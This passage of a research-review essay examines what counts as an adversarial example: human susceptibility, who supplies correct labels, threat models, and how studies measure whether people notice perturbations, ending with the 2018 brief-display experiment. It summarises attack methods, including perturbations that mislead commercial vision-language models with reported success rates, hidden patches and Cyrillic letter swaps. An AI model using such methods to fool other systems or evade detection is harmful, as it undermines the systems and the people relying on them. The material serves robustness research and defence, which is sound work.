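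The formula also assumes the same viewing conditions in both tasks. People who can tell two pictures apart side by side with unlimited time may be unable to do so when the pictures are shown for 65 milliseconds, so a result from one setting does not establish the limit for the other.

### A worked example

Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychophysics, shows how these quantities might be related. Suppose each look at a picture gives the viewer some evidence, expressed as a number. Positive numbers are evidence for "cat" and negative numbers are evidence for "dog", so the viewer answers "cat" whenever the number is above 0. The number varies from look to look around an average m, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Lesmes and colleagues use the same kind of noise in their model of how people detect faint signals.

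The chance of answering "cat" is then Φ(m), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below m. A perturbation towards "dog" lowers the average from m₁ to m₂. In a two-interval test, the viewer takes the look with more evidence for "cat" to be the clean picture, and is right with probability Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√2), where the √2 appears because the comparison combines the noise of two looks.

| Average evidence, clean → altered | "Cat" answers, clean → altered | Correct in two-interval test |
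|---|---|---|
| +0.1 → −0.1 | 54% → 46% | 56% |
| +0.5 → −0.5 | 69% → 31% | 76% |
| +3 → +2 | 99.9% → 97.7% | 76% |
| +2 → −2 | 97.7% → 2.3% | over 99% |

Moving the evidence from +0.1 to −0.1 changes the most common answer from "cat" to "dog", although the viewer can hardly tell the pictures apart. The effect is only 8 percentage points, and the original picture was already highly ambiguous. Moving the evidence from +2 to −2 turns a clear cat into a clear dog, and the viewer would detect that change almost every time.

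The two middle rows have the same discrimination score because the evidence moves by 1 in both. But the change lowers "cat" answers by 38 points when the picture is near the boundary and by about 2 points when it plainly shows a cat. In this model, a change that is hard to detect can sway people on doubtful pictures but has little effect on obvious ones. A brief display reduces the evidence relative to the noise, which makes more pictures doubtful. This is one reason to expect an effect at 65 milliseconds that would vanish with a longer look.

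These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real viewers. The model assumes that all the relevant evidence fits on a single scale, that the noise is equally large for both pictures and independent from look to look, and that the viewer's boundary stays at 0. It also assumes that the viewer uses only the category evidence to tell the pictures apart. Real perturbations often add a visible texture, which would raise the discrimination score without making the animal look any more like a dog. Unequal noise would also help the viewer, because the best decision would then use the difference in spread as well as in averages, as *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* explains.

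### A name for the gap between machines and people

Someone who prefers the narrow definition could accept that it makes people immune and not consider that a flaw, since the term may be meant to name a difference between machines and people. Ultrasound is defined as sound too high for people to hear, and nobody objects that this makes it inaudible to people by definition.

Some current research uses the term this way. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes adversarial attacks as perturbations "imperceptible to humans that fool neural networks", and explains them by a mismatch between human and machine categories. Some of the experiments used small colour photographs made up of 3,072 numbers each. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that photographs of one kind of object, such as cats, vary along only about 10 to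 20 independent directions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently classifies as "cat" vary along about 3,060. Many of those images look like noise to a person. The researchers argue that a set this large comes close to every other picture, so a small change is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were harder to fool.

Assuming that people are unaffected does no harm for this purpose, but it becomes a problem when someone asks whether they are in fact unaffected. Suppose an experiment found that a tiny perturbation made most viewers call a banana a crocodile. Under a definition that guarantees human immunity, the researchers would have to conclude that the picture was not an adversarial example. The statement "adversarial examples do not fool people" would be true by definition, so it would not predict anything about what people see. Researchers would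 need a new name for small, calculated changes that alter human answers, and could then ask the original question about those.

Only an experiment, not a definition, can settle whether people are immune to adversarial examples, and the answer has practical consequences. Elsayed and colleagues reasoned that if the human brain resists some class of adversarial examples, such resistance is possible, and engineers could look for a similar mechanism. If the brain is vulnerable too, security researchers should perhaps put less effort into making networks robust and more into building systems that stay secure when a network makes a mistake.

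Salvatore and colleagues also treat whether people are fooled as a factual question when they write that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. Their formal definition leaves that question open, because it limits the size of the perturbation (to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, in the L-infinity norm) and doesn't mention perception. They add only that such a limit often makes the change imperceptible.

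### Limiting the pixels instead

A limit on pixel changes restricts the picture, not the viewer's reaction to it. Similarly, defining ultrasound as sound above 20,000 cycles per second leaves open whether people can hear some of it, and a hearing test could be used to check. Nobody can hear ultrasound if the word is defined as sound that people cannot hear.

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* applies the usual norm-limited definition to a human observer instead of a classifier. If epsilon, the limit on pixel changes, is large enough, anyone can be "fooled", because the attacker can replace a photograph of bananas with one of a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos therefore set epsilon at 0.01 in the L-infinity norm on the 0 to 1 scale, which is enough to make a standard network label the bananas a crocodile. They believe no such perturbation would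 do this to a person, but acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown.

Wichmann and Geirhos are among the firmest critics of the idea that people have adversarial examples, but under their definition an experiment could prove them wrong, and they specify what it would have to show. Viewers would have to choose between "banana" and "crocodile", look directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and pick "crocodile" because of a perturbation no larger than 0.01.

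A pixel limit does not guarantee that people will be unaffected either. Robustness benchmarks usually assume that changing pixel values by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale never changes the class a person perceives. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) disputes this. It reports that perturbations within this limit that fooled a classifier combining several resolutions of the same image "not infrequently" affected human perception in similar ways. This is an informal observation about one type of model, and much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment with viewers. But such pictures could be evidence against human immunity, and a definition that required imperceptibility would exclude them.

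Researchers can also measure degrees of susceptibility. Henderson and colleagues propose "adversarial gain", which divides the change in a system's output by the change in its input, each measured by a chosen distance metric. They suggest measuring it in people as well as models. Their possible example of high gain in human vision is "the dress", a photograph whose colours people disagree about. On this scale, people could be less susceptible than networks without being immune.

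## Who decides that an answer is a mistake?

Under the 2017 definition, an adversarial example is meant to cause a mistake, so somebody has to know the right answer. Goodfellow removed human perception from the definition, but that does not determine what the right answer is. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to define for a perturbed picture, which probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene. What the original photograph showed cannot settle the question alone. If the limit on changes to the picture were large enough, an attacker could turn a cat into a dog pixel by pixel, and few people would say the result still showed a cat.

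Other tasks don't have this difficulty. The number 91 is 7 × 13, so it is not prime even if everyone thinks it is. Henderson and colleagues give malware as another example. An attacker can disguise a malicious program so that a detector labels it safe, but the program is still malicious, so the label is wrong even if a human analyst agrees with it. An investigator can find out what a program does by running it, but there is no similar test for what a perturbed picture shows.

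### Candidates for the right answer

The easiest way to label an altered image is to copy the clean image's label. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer to an image x, O(x) the correct label of x, and x′ the altered version of x. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* sorts earlier definitions of adversarial examples by whether they compare f(x′) with f(x), O(x) or O(x′). Only a comparison with O(x′), the altered image's own correct label, establishes that the answer is wrong. Copying the clean image's label means comparing with O(x), which gives the same result only if small changes never alter the correct label, an assumption the paper calls "truth proximity".

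The paper's study of simple logical rules shows the problem with assuming that a changed input keeps its original label. Suppose the correct answer for a string of bits is "yes" when three particular bits are all 1, and a classifier has learned exactly this rule, so it never makes a mistake. Flipping some of those bits can still change its answer, as it should, and for a random string the smallest such change takes about 1.6 flips on average. A researcher who assumed that the labels stayed the same would count each of these changes as a successful attack and conclude that a perfect classifier was fragile.

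Another option is to ask people and give them as long as they want. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people agree about 1,008 computer-generated pictures, which are not photographs of real objects. Each picture was designed to make two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagree, so that one might answer "lion" and the other "container ship". Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture. Any two people who judged the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The classifiers matched individual people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make them disagree.

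People can therefore answer fairly consistently even when a picture is not of a real object. But the participants had to pick one of two labels, so their agreement on "lion" shows only that it fitted better than the other label. Pairs of participants also disagreed almost a fifth of the time, so some pictures have no clear answer.

A theorist can instead assume an ideal oracle. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines O as a function that gives the true label of any possible image, or places it in a "garbage class" if it has none. The broad definition can then be stated exactly: x′ is adversarial if somebody created it so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Researchers still need people to estimate O, however. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues asked a group of people to label the images and accepted a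 label when at least 70% agreed on it.

### What the 2018 paper assumed

Elsayed and colleagues relied on both copied labels and the judgment of unhurried viewers. They gave each altered image the label of its clean original, assuming that the perturbation was too small to change the true class. To support this assumption, they noted that the altered images generally seemed to belong to the same class when a person viewed them without a time limit, and they invited readers to check the printed examples. They also ran a small survey with long viewing times.

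When a hurried participant says a perturbed image of a cat shows a dog, the answer is a mistake if unhurried viewers still see a cat and they are right. It is reasonable to trust the unhurried viewers because they see the same picture and can extract more information from it. If they also saw a dog, the participant might have been correct.

This reasoning doesn't apply to people who can look for as long as they like, because no better-informed viewer is left to correct them. Suppose a perturbation makes nearly everyone call the cat a dog, however long they look. They were fooled if the copied label is right, but if careful human judgment sets the standard, the picture now shows a dog and nobody made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues wrote that studies of people with unlimited viewing time would need "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans". They printed one picture that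 raises this problem, but did not use it in the experiment. It shows a cat that already resembled a dog and, after the perturbation, looks like one even on long viewing.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* describes the 2018 images as confusing enough that "I do not know" would have been a plausible answer, but participants faced a forced choice and could not give it. Some of their errors may have been guesses about pictures they had failed to recognize, which is a weaker kind of mistake than seeing a dog.

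### Where copied labels fail

Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes to the handwritten digits in MNIST that stay within the usual limits but alter what people see. For each digit, their program searched the training images for the nearest example of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits.

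| L-infinity limit (0 to 1 scale) | How the changes were made | Digits that people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | By program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | By program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Goodfellow found that the closest pair of different digits, leaving out 1s, was 0.76 apart, which made a limit of 0.3 look safe. But he measured the distance between two clean digits, and people can read a 9 that is far from perfect. With a limit of 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten part of the black background from 0 to 0.4 to make a new stroke.

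Other researchers had trained a network and proved that it keeps the correct label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is valid, but it only guarantees that the network's label will stay the same, and that label is wrong if the alteration has turned the digit into a different one.

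Training networks to resist perturbations made this failure more common. Among the digits whose label had changed at a limit of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51%, while five defended networks agreed on 8 to 27%. Some of the five had not been designed for changes of that kind or size.

A smaller limit reduces the problem but excludes many harmless changes, because they are larger than the smallest change that alters an image's class. In one of the paper's illustrations, an edit that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple has the same L2 norm as random noise that nobody would notice. A network that treats all changes of this size alike, whether by keeping its answer or changing it, will misclassify either the pineapple or the noisy goldfinch.

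A better measure of distance would solve this if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone who had the measure could take one labelled example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest example, and that label would always be correct. So researchers cannot expect to find a distance that makes copied labels safe before they have solved the recognition problem.

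### Attacked photographs that people get wrong

Handwritten digits are unusually simple, and 0.4 is a large limit. But in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found the same problem in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at the standard L-infinity limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They trained a network that kept the original label for 73.71% of 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that the network got wrong.

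The researchers counted the original label as valid if at least two of the four gave it, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. 727 pictures failed this test. The researchers called 39% of these "deceptive", meaning the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object. If people would have got the other 7,371 pictures right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, which implies about 64% on the pictures they labelled.

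The 90% figure is thus partly an assumption, and it comes from three people who knew the project. The attack was aimed at the network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them. But it agrees with a separate prediction, based on curves fitted to the networks' performance, that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% even with unlimited computing power. With the invalid pictures removed, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

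Bartoldson and colleagues describe such pictures in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They caption one set of examples as "showing brittleness in human visual perception", which implies that people were fooled. In their analysis, they call the pictures invalid because they no longer fit their labels, in which case the people who rejected those labels were right. The two descriptions judge the same human answers against different reference labels.

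The result also weakens any argument from size alone. The perturbations in the 2018 experiment were four times as large as those in these CIFAR-10 pictures, though they were applied to more detailed pictures and mostly made with ordinary networks. Support for the 2018 assumption comes instead from the check with unhurried viewers, which the CIFAR-10 pictures failed.

### Adversarial gain

Henderson and colleagues tried to manage without a known right answer. Their measure, adversarial gain, reflects the idea that a small change to the input should produce a proportionally small change in the output:

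gain = D_out( f(x), f(x′) ) / D_in( x, x′ ),

where D_in and D_out are the chosen distances. To find out what counts as unusual, they computed the same ratio for randomly drawn pairs of ordinary examples. A gain far above the ordinary level suggests a mistake but does not prove one.

One example in the paper is a line from a film review that places a performance among an actor's "best screen work". A classifier rated the line almost 100% positive. After an attack inserted the words "cram cheesy", the classifier rated it 66% negative. The distance between the two sets of probabilities (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69) was 0.31. The distance between the two sentences was 0.22, as measured by a program that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. Dividing the first rounded distance by the second gives a gain of about 1.4, and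 the paper reports 1.34.

The average gain was 0.85 for ordinary pairs of reviews and 13.75 for attacked reviews, though the second figure has a very wide margin of error. The gain of 1.34 is therefore close to normal, and Henderson and colleagues conclude that the classifier is less likely to have made a mistake. Calling a film cheesy does change the verdict. In another review, replacing "dumb" with "ineffective" moved the rating from 99% positive to 99% negative. The gain there was 4.94, which is more suspicious.

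The verdict depends heavily on the distance measure. If D_in is the number of words changed, the "cheesy" example has a gain of 0.31 / 2, or about 0.16. That is about twenty times the ordinary level of 0.008 for this measure, whereas the gain under the previous measure was less than twice the ordinary level. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that their distances are imperfect and suggest learning a suitable one for each task. The proof by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that doing this perfectly would be hard.

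In this scheme, human perception stands in for the oracle. Henderson and colleagues observe that the labels in image collections record what people perceived, not verified facts. Measuring people's gain could therefore help show how reliable human perception is as a substitute in ambiguous cases. Henderson and colleagues' possible human case, "the dress", fits the formula only loosely, because gain compares one system's answers to two inputs, whereas different people gave different answers to one photograph of the dress. To establish high gain, an experimenter would have to show that a slight change to the photograph switches one person's answer. Unlike a perturbed cat, the dress has a known answer, because the real garment is blue and black.

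### Large changes that leave the label intact

Gain also misses any error in which the output should have changed but did not. The altered digits that networks kept labelling as before have a gain of zero or nearly so. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, proposes studying a more extreme version of this failure, an idea he first published in 2022 and that other researchers reached independently in 2025. The attacker must make a large change and keep the classifier's answer the same:

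D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y,

where y is the original label. The method repeatedly adjusts the picture to keep the classifier confident in y, and pushes it back out whenever it comes closer to the original than ε. The label that stays intact is the classifier's. To people, the object gradually dissolves into coloured noise.

Borji asked five people to label altured CIFAR-10 photographs and allowed them to answer "cannot tell". They named 85% of the clean pictures correctly. At an L2 distance of 16 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is a typical change of about 74 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, they named 8% correctly and answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The classifier gave the original label every time, with almost complete confidence. An adversarially trained network that resisted 45% of ordinary attacks also kept its label on all of these pictures. The human figures at that distance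 come from only 12 judgments, and people did equally badly with random noise of the same size, so the experiment mainly confirms that the pictures had become unrecognizable.

Judged by the copied label, the classifier scored 100%, so there were no mistakes to explain. An oracle would put most of these pictures in the garbage class, which would make the classifier's confident answers on them mistakes. The classifier can fairly be blamed for these even though it has no way to answer "none of these", because it could have spread its probability across its ten categories.

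## When does an attack have to go unnoticed?

An attack has to go unnoticed only if somebody could notice it and stop it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore leave imperceptibility out of the definition of an adversarial example and treat it as part of the threat model, the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. They complain that research on defences has skipped this step. In the more than fifty papers they surveyed, the attacker nearly always received a randomly chosen picture and could change it only within a norm limit. Almost none of the papers discussed at length a real system that faced such an attacker.

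### What the attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues describe five levels of freedom an attacker may have. At the strictest level, the attacker must start from a picture somebody else has chosen, and the altered version must be indistinguishable from the original. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would face this restriction and found no compelling example. A less visible change often helps the attacker, who can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one or a different starting picture. The restriction would be absolute only if an observer had the original, compared the two and acted on any difference.

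Some attackers have to preserve particular content but can change it visibly. Suppose somebody streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and a program shuts down any stream that matches the copyrighted broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture, add a large background or film a television screen. There is no reason to hide these changes from the viewers, because they want the stream to stay up and will tolerate the changes as long as they can enjoy the match.

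Other attackers may submit anything that does not look suspicious. In one of the paper's cases, cameras scan a restricted area for the faces of banned people, while guards who do not know those faces watch for odd behaviour. A banned person can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Nobody compares the disguised face with the undisguised one, so it does not matter how different they are. If there are no guards, the disguise does not need to look like a face.

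A spammer has more freedom over content than the pirate, who must deliver one particular match. The message has to advertise something, but it can use any wording or layout. Spammers who send their advertisements as images often compose them from scratch to avoid detection, so there is no original picture for them to resemble. Similarly, malware has to work but doesn't have to look like any earlier program.

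Finally, some attackers can submit any input. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold any object in front of the camera, because no one else is watching. The thief still has to make the object, but it doesn't matter if it looks suspicious.

### Who is watching the traffic sign?

The usual example of a dangerous attack is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argues that there is "no point in assuming imperceptibility". To the objection that somebody would notice and report a visible alteration, he replies that an attacker can wait until nobody is watching, and that people cannot check every input, especially when a system runs at a large scale. Checking faces by hand, for example, would defeat the purpose of an automatic system that verifies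 millions of them.

The argument shows that an attack can succeed without being invisible, but its conclusion is too strong. A picture sent to an online service takes effect immediately, whereas an altered sign has to stay in place until the target car arrives, and a driver or road worker may notice it first. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety would sometimes strengthen the attack on a sign.

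They doubt, however, that a saboteur would bother with an adversarial example. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs down, so a self-driving car has to stay safe when one is missing. They think that when an attacker has an easier method that doesn't involve a labelling error, research on adversarial examples may be missing something important about the system's security.

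Borji proposes dropping the size limit and counting any change that fools the model but leaves the correct label intact. This resembles Suggala and colleagues' definition without its norm limit, and it covers visible changes such as rotation and blur as well as faint patterns. Researchers would then measure accuracy as the change grows and plot a curve like those used in psychophysics. The curve would show whether a model does well up to the usual limit but fails just beyond it, which a single score at that limit would not. But researchers could no longer simply reuse the original labels.

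### Text

If adversarial examples had to be imperceptible in every kind of input, researchers would have very few to study in text. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, an earlier version of their paper, that changing even one character of a text is perceptible. A pixel value can change by one step in 255, but no change from one letter to another is comparably small.

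Some changes to text are invisible to readers. For example, many typefaces draw the Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart identically, so swapping them changes only what the computer receives. But attackers do not need invisible changes, and adversarial inputs to language models are often plainly readable.

Someone could require imperceptibility for images but not for text. It would then no longer be part of the general definition of "adversarial example", and researchers would have to decide whether it matters for each kind of system. Gilmer and colleagues ask for much the same thing when they call for a threat model.

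### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act uses wording close to the 2017 definition. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Act makes some of its ethical principles legally binding for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page states that providers of these systems must take measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article identifies as adversarial examples or model evasion. The article does not mention the size of the change or whether people can see it, so a large sticker on a sign would qualify.

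The article also requires the measures to suit the circumstances and the risks. Whether anybody would notice an attack can therefore affect which protection is appropriate, but not whether the input is an adversarial example. A separate paragraph covers errors and faults in general, so the same misleading photograph could fall under different paragraphs depending on whether somebody submitted it to cause a mistake or took it with no such intent.

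*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no separate category for visibility, though visibility could affect what an attacker is able to do. Its introductory examples include stop signs that a system misclassified as speed limit signs, and people wearing glasses whom a system misidentified in high-security settings. A guard could see the glasses without finding them suspicious.

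### Measuring what people notice

When a threat model does require an attack to go unnoticed, researchers need a way to check that it does. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, borrow a device from cryptography called a distinguisher. It receives an input and answers 1 for "adversarial" or 0 for "benign". Its success is the gap

ζ = | P(answer 1, given an adversarial input) − P(answer 1, given a benign input) |.

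If ζ is 0, the answers carry no information and the attack is indistinguishable. When the two kinds of input are equally common, a gap of ζ allows an accuracy of (1 + ζ)/2, as with a shift in category answers.

The distinguisher can be a person comparing pictures side by side, a guard glancing at a face, or an automatic filter, so each of the situations Gilmer and colleagues describe can have its own test. Fenaux and Kerschbaum keep this test separate from their definition of an adversarial example, which requires only that someone crafted the input to make a model answer wrongly and that the model did so.

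They concede that a gap of exactly 0 is unrealistic, and define a looser standard called stealth, which requires the gap to shrink at least as fast as log(n)/n, up to a constant factor, where n is the total number of adversarial and benign inputs. This standard is hard to apply to people. A cryptographer can make a code harder to break by lengthening the key, but adding pictures to a collection does not by itself make viewers worse at spotting the altered ones.

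In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that commercial AI models would describe a different picture. To see whether people noticed, they showed participants 25 altered and 25 clean photographs in random order and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". They averaged the results over ten groups of participants.

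| L-infinity limit (0 to 255 scale) | Altered images identified | Clean images labelled "clean" | Gap ζ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42% | 98% | 0.40 | 70% |
| 8 | 27.4% | 93.1% | 0.21 | 60% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that participants failed to flag 58% of the altered images at size 16, even though they were looking for them. But the participants also hardly ever called a clean image perturbed, so they were cautious about flagging images as well as unable to see some of the changes. In the equal-noise model from signal detection theory, equally sensitive viewers without that caution would be right about 82% of the time at size 16 and 67% at size 8. The altered images were therefore easier to detect than the detection rates of 42% and 27.4% suggest.

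A 58% chance of passing may be enough for an attacker who needs to get one picture past a reviewer. An attacker who needs ten pictures to all pass would succeed about 0.4% of the time, if the reviewer's decisions were independent. A smaller limit on the change makes it harder to notice but can weaken the attack. Lowering the limit from 16 to 8 reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 69% on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, though only from 100% to 98% on xAI's Grok 4.7.

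### A tolerance for human ratings

Some attacks have no limit on pixel changes. They recolour a wall, for example, or redraw the picture with an image generator, and their designers often say the results look natural. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for testing this claim. Participants see one picture at a time and rate it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack counts as imperceptible if the average ratings of altered and real pictures differ by no more than 0.2. The researchers based this tolerance on how much the average for real pictures varied across simulated samples of participants.

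Fazlija and colleagues accept that an attack goes unnoticed only if there is statistical evidence that any difference is within the tolerance, because a study that finds no significant difference may have been too small. They tested six attacks on 346 people in separate experiments, and none met this requirement. Each person first passed tests of colour vision and comprehension, then rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures and completed six attention checks.

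| Attack | Method | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Difference | Attempts that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Image generator | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 8% |
| ACA | Image generator | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.9 | 43% |
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | −1.06 | 0.92 | 2.0 | 14% |
| DiffAttack | Image generator | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.4 | 45% |
| cAdv | Recolouring | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.6 | 31% |
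| Natural Color Fool | Recolouring | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.7 | 92% |

Even the best attack missed the tolerance by a wide margin. But the classifier was adversarially trained, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than they would have needed against an ordinary network. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this as one reason some of the pictures looked worse than those in the papers that introduced the attacks.

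The test compares average ratings, so an attack could pass even if people noticed some of its pictures. Suppose real pictures average 0.9, and most altered ones do too, but a few are so obviously altered that everybody rates them −2. The attack could stay within the tolerance with nearly 7% of its pictures like this. That might be harmless in a research comparison, but it would matter to an attacker whom a single detection would expose.

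Fazlija and colleagues also include the tolerance in their definition of an "unrestricted adversarial example", which further requires that people keep the original label and the classifier gets it wrong. By this definition, none of the six attacks was shown to produce adversarial examples, yet they still call the outputs adversarial examples. Natural Color Fool was the easiest attack to spot, but it fooled the classifier in 92% of attempts, and a system with no human reviewer would be exposed to it. The results are easier to describe if "adversarial example" covers all these pictures and visibility is measured separately.

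### Small changes that people see and large ones they miss

A norm is a poor guide to what people notice, because they do not see a picture as a list of pixel values. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole image by one pixel. Hardly anyone would notice, yet for most images the change is large in any of the usual norms. If the image shows a black letter on a white page, some pixels at the letter's edge go from 255 to 0, the largest possible change in the L-infinity norm. Conversely, Borji notes that a change with a small norm can be conspicuous if it removes an important edge.

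Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, exploited this difference to make an adversarial patch that people rarely notice. A patch attack alters only one region of the picture, and earlier patches were often as conspicuous as stickers. Their method selects a region that matters to the classifier but has enough texture to hide changes. It then alters the pixels' brightness while keeping their basic colour, and penalises changes where the surface is smooth. The patch covers 14% of the picture, with no fixed limit on how much a pixel may change.

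They compared it with an older approach that applies the repeated gradient method to one region, with an L-infinity limit of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Each of 28 participants saw 20 pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered, with ten pairs for each method. Participants could answer that the left picture, the right picture, both or neither looked altered. They identified the altered picture 94.5% of the time for the older method and 4.2% for the new one.

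All the participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples, so inexperience does not explain the low figure of 4.2%. But that figure is not comparable with a forced-choice score, because participants with only a faint suspicion could answer "both clean". The obvious patches in the other pairs may also have made images with faint patches seem clean by comparison. The study does not establish that the hidden changes were larger than the visible ones, since the new method stops once the classifier is 90% confident in the wrong answer. It does show that a limit of 16 did not keep a patch hidden, and that a patch without a limit could go unnoticed.

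In a second test by Zhao and colleagues, four attacks had the same L-infinity limit of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 altered pictures, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half the pictures, these figures rank the attacks but are not detection rates. The ranking also did not match the size of the changes in the two other norms the researchers measured, since SSA-CWA's changes were slightly larger than AnyAttack's in both.

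When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic measures of image quality into one score, its ranking of attacks did not match human judgment, even though such measures are meant to be closer to it. Natural Color Fool came first, although people found its changes the most obvious. The two attacks with the smallest difference in human ratings came last.

Measuring the picture alone can't determine whether people will notice a change, because noticing also depends on the viewer. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it depends on how long people have to look and whether they have a reason to search for a difference. The participants in these studies knew that some pictures were altered, but a driver passing a stop sign usually has no such warning.

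## What did the 2018 experiment do, and what did it find?

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed for networks also affect human perception. Most researchers assumed they did not, but nobody had tested this thoroughly. The team suspected that they did because of transfer, in which one perturbation misleads many networks with different designs. Such a perturbation may be changing features that any good visual system uses, including the human one. They showed photographs to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each and asked them to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

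Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues already had informal evidence that adversarial examples might affect people. The slides for their September talk, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (2018), include a photograph of a cat altered to make one, five or ten networks classify it as a dog. They tested each version on two other networks. Both still classified the image as a cat when the attack had targeted one network, one switched to "dog" when it had targeted five, and both switched when it had targeted ten. The cat also looked more like a dog to people as the number of targeted networks grew. In an early version of the paper, they caution against reading too much into this, because the picture may simply have been turning into a genuine example of a dog.

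### Why the pictures appeared so briefly

People with time to look can tell cats from dogs almost perfectly, so the researchers showed each image only briefly to lower accuracy enough for a small influence to be detectable. The short display also made the comparison with networks fairer. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones, whereas the ten networks had no feedback. People also explore a scene by moving their eyes, while a network receives the whole picture at once. A short display followed by a mask leaves little time for feedback or eye movements.

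These choices all made an effect easier to find, which is reasonable in a first test of whether any effect exists. But the results apply only to people who see a picture for about 65 milliseconds.

### Making the pictures

The photographs came from ImageNet, whose thousand categories include many that most people cannot name, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". Elsayed and colleagues merged some of these categories into six familiar classes and arranged them in three pairs: cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. They calculated a network's probability for "dog" by adding its probabilities for all the breeds in that class.

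They left out photographs that a participant could have sorted by overall colour or brightness. In the cat and dog group, for example, they dropped pictures with large green lawns, because nearly all of those showed dogs. They also kept only photographs that all ten networks classified correctly before any change.

The researchers used the repeated gradient method with a step of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. They combined the networks by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for the target class, whereas Liu and colleagues had used the ordinary average. The L-infinity limit was 32 for most pictures. If a finished perturbation fell short of the limit, they scaled it up so that every perturbation in a condition had the same L-infinity norm.

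A change of 32 would push very dark or very bright pixels outside the range a screen can display, so the researchers first rescaled the pixel values of every photograph to between 40 and 215. This lowered the contrast by almost a third in both the clean and the altered pictures, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

Each network also received the picture through a "retinal layer", a program that imitates the uneven sharpness of the eye. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. A network could react to a fine pattern in the corner of a picture that a person looking at the centre would be unable to see. The layer calculates how far each point lies from the centre of gaze, as an angle:

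θ = arctan( distance from the centre of the picture / distance from the viewer to the screen ).

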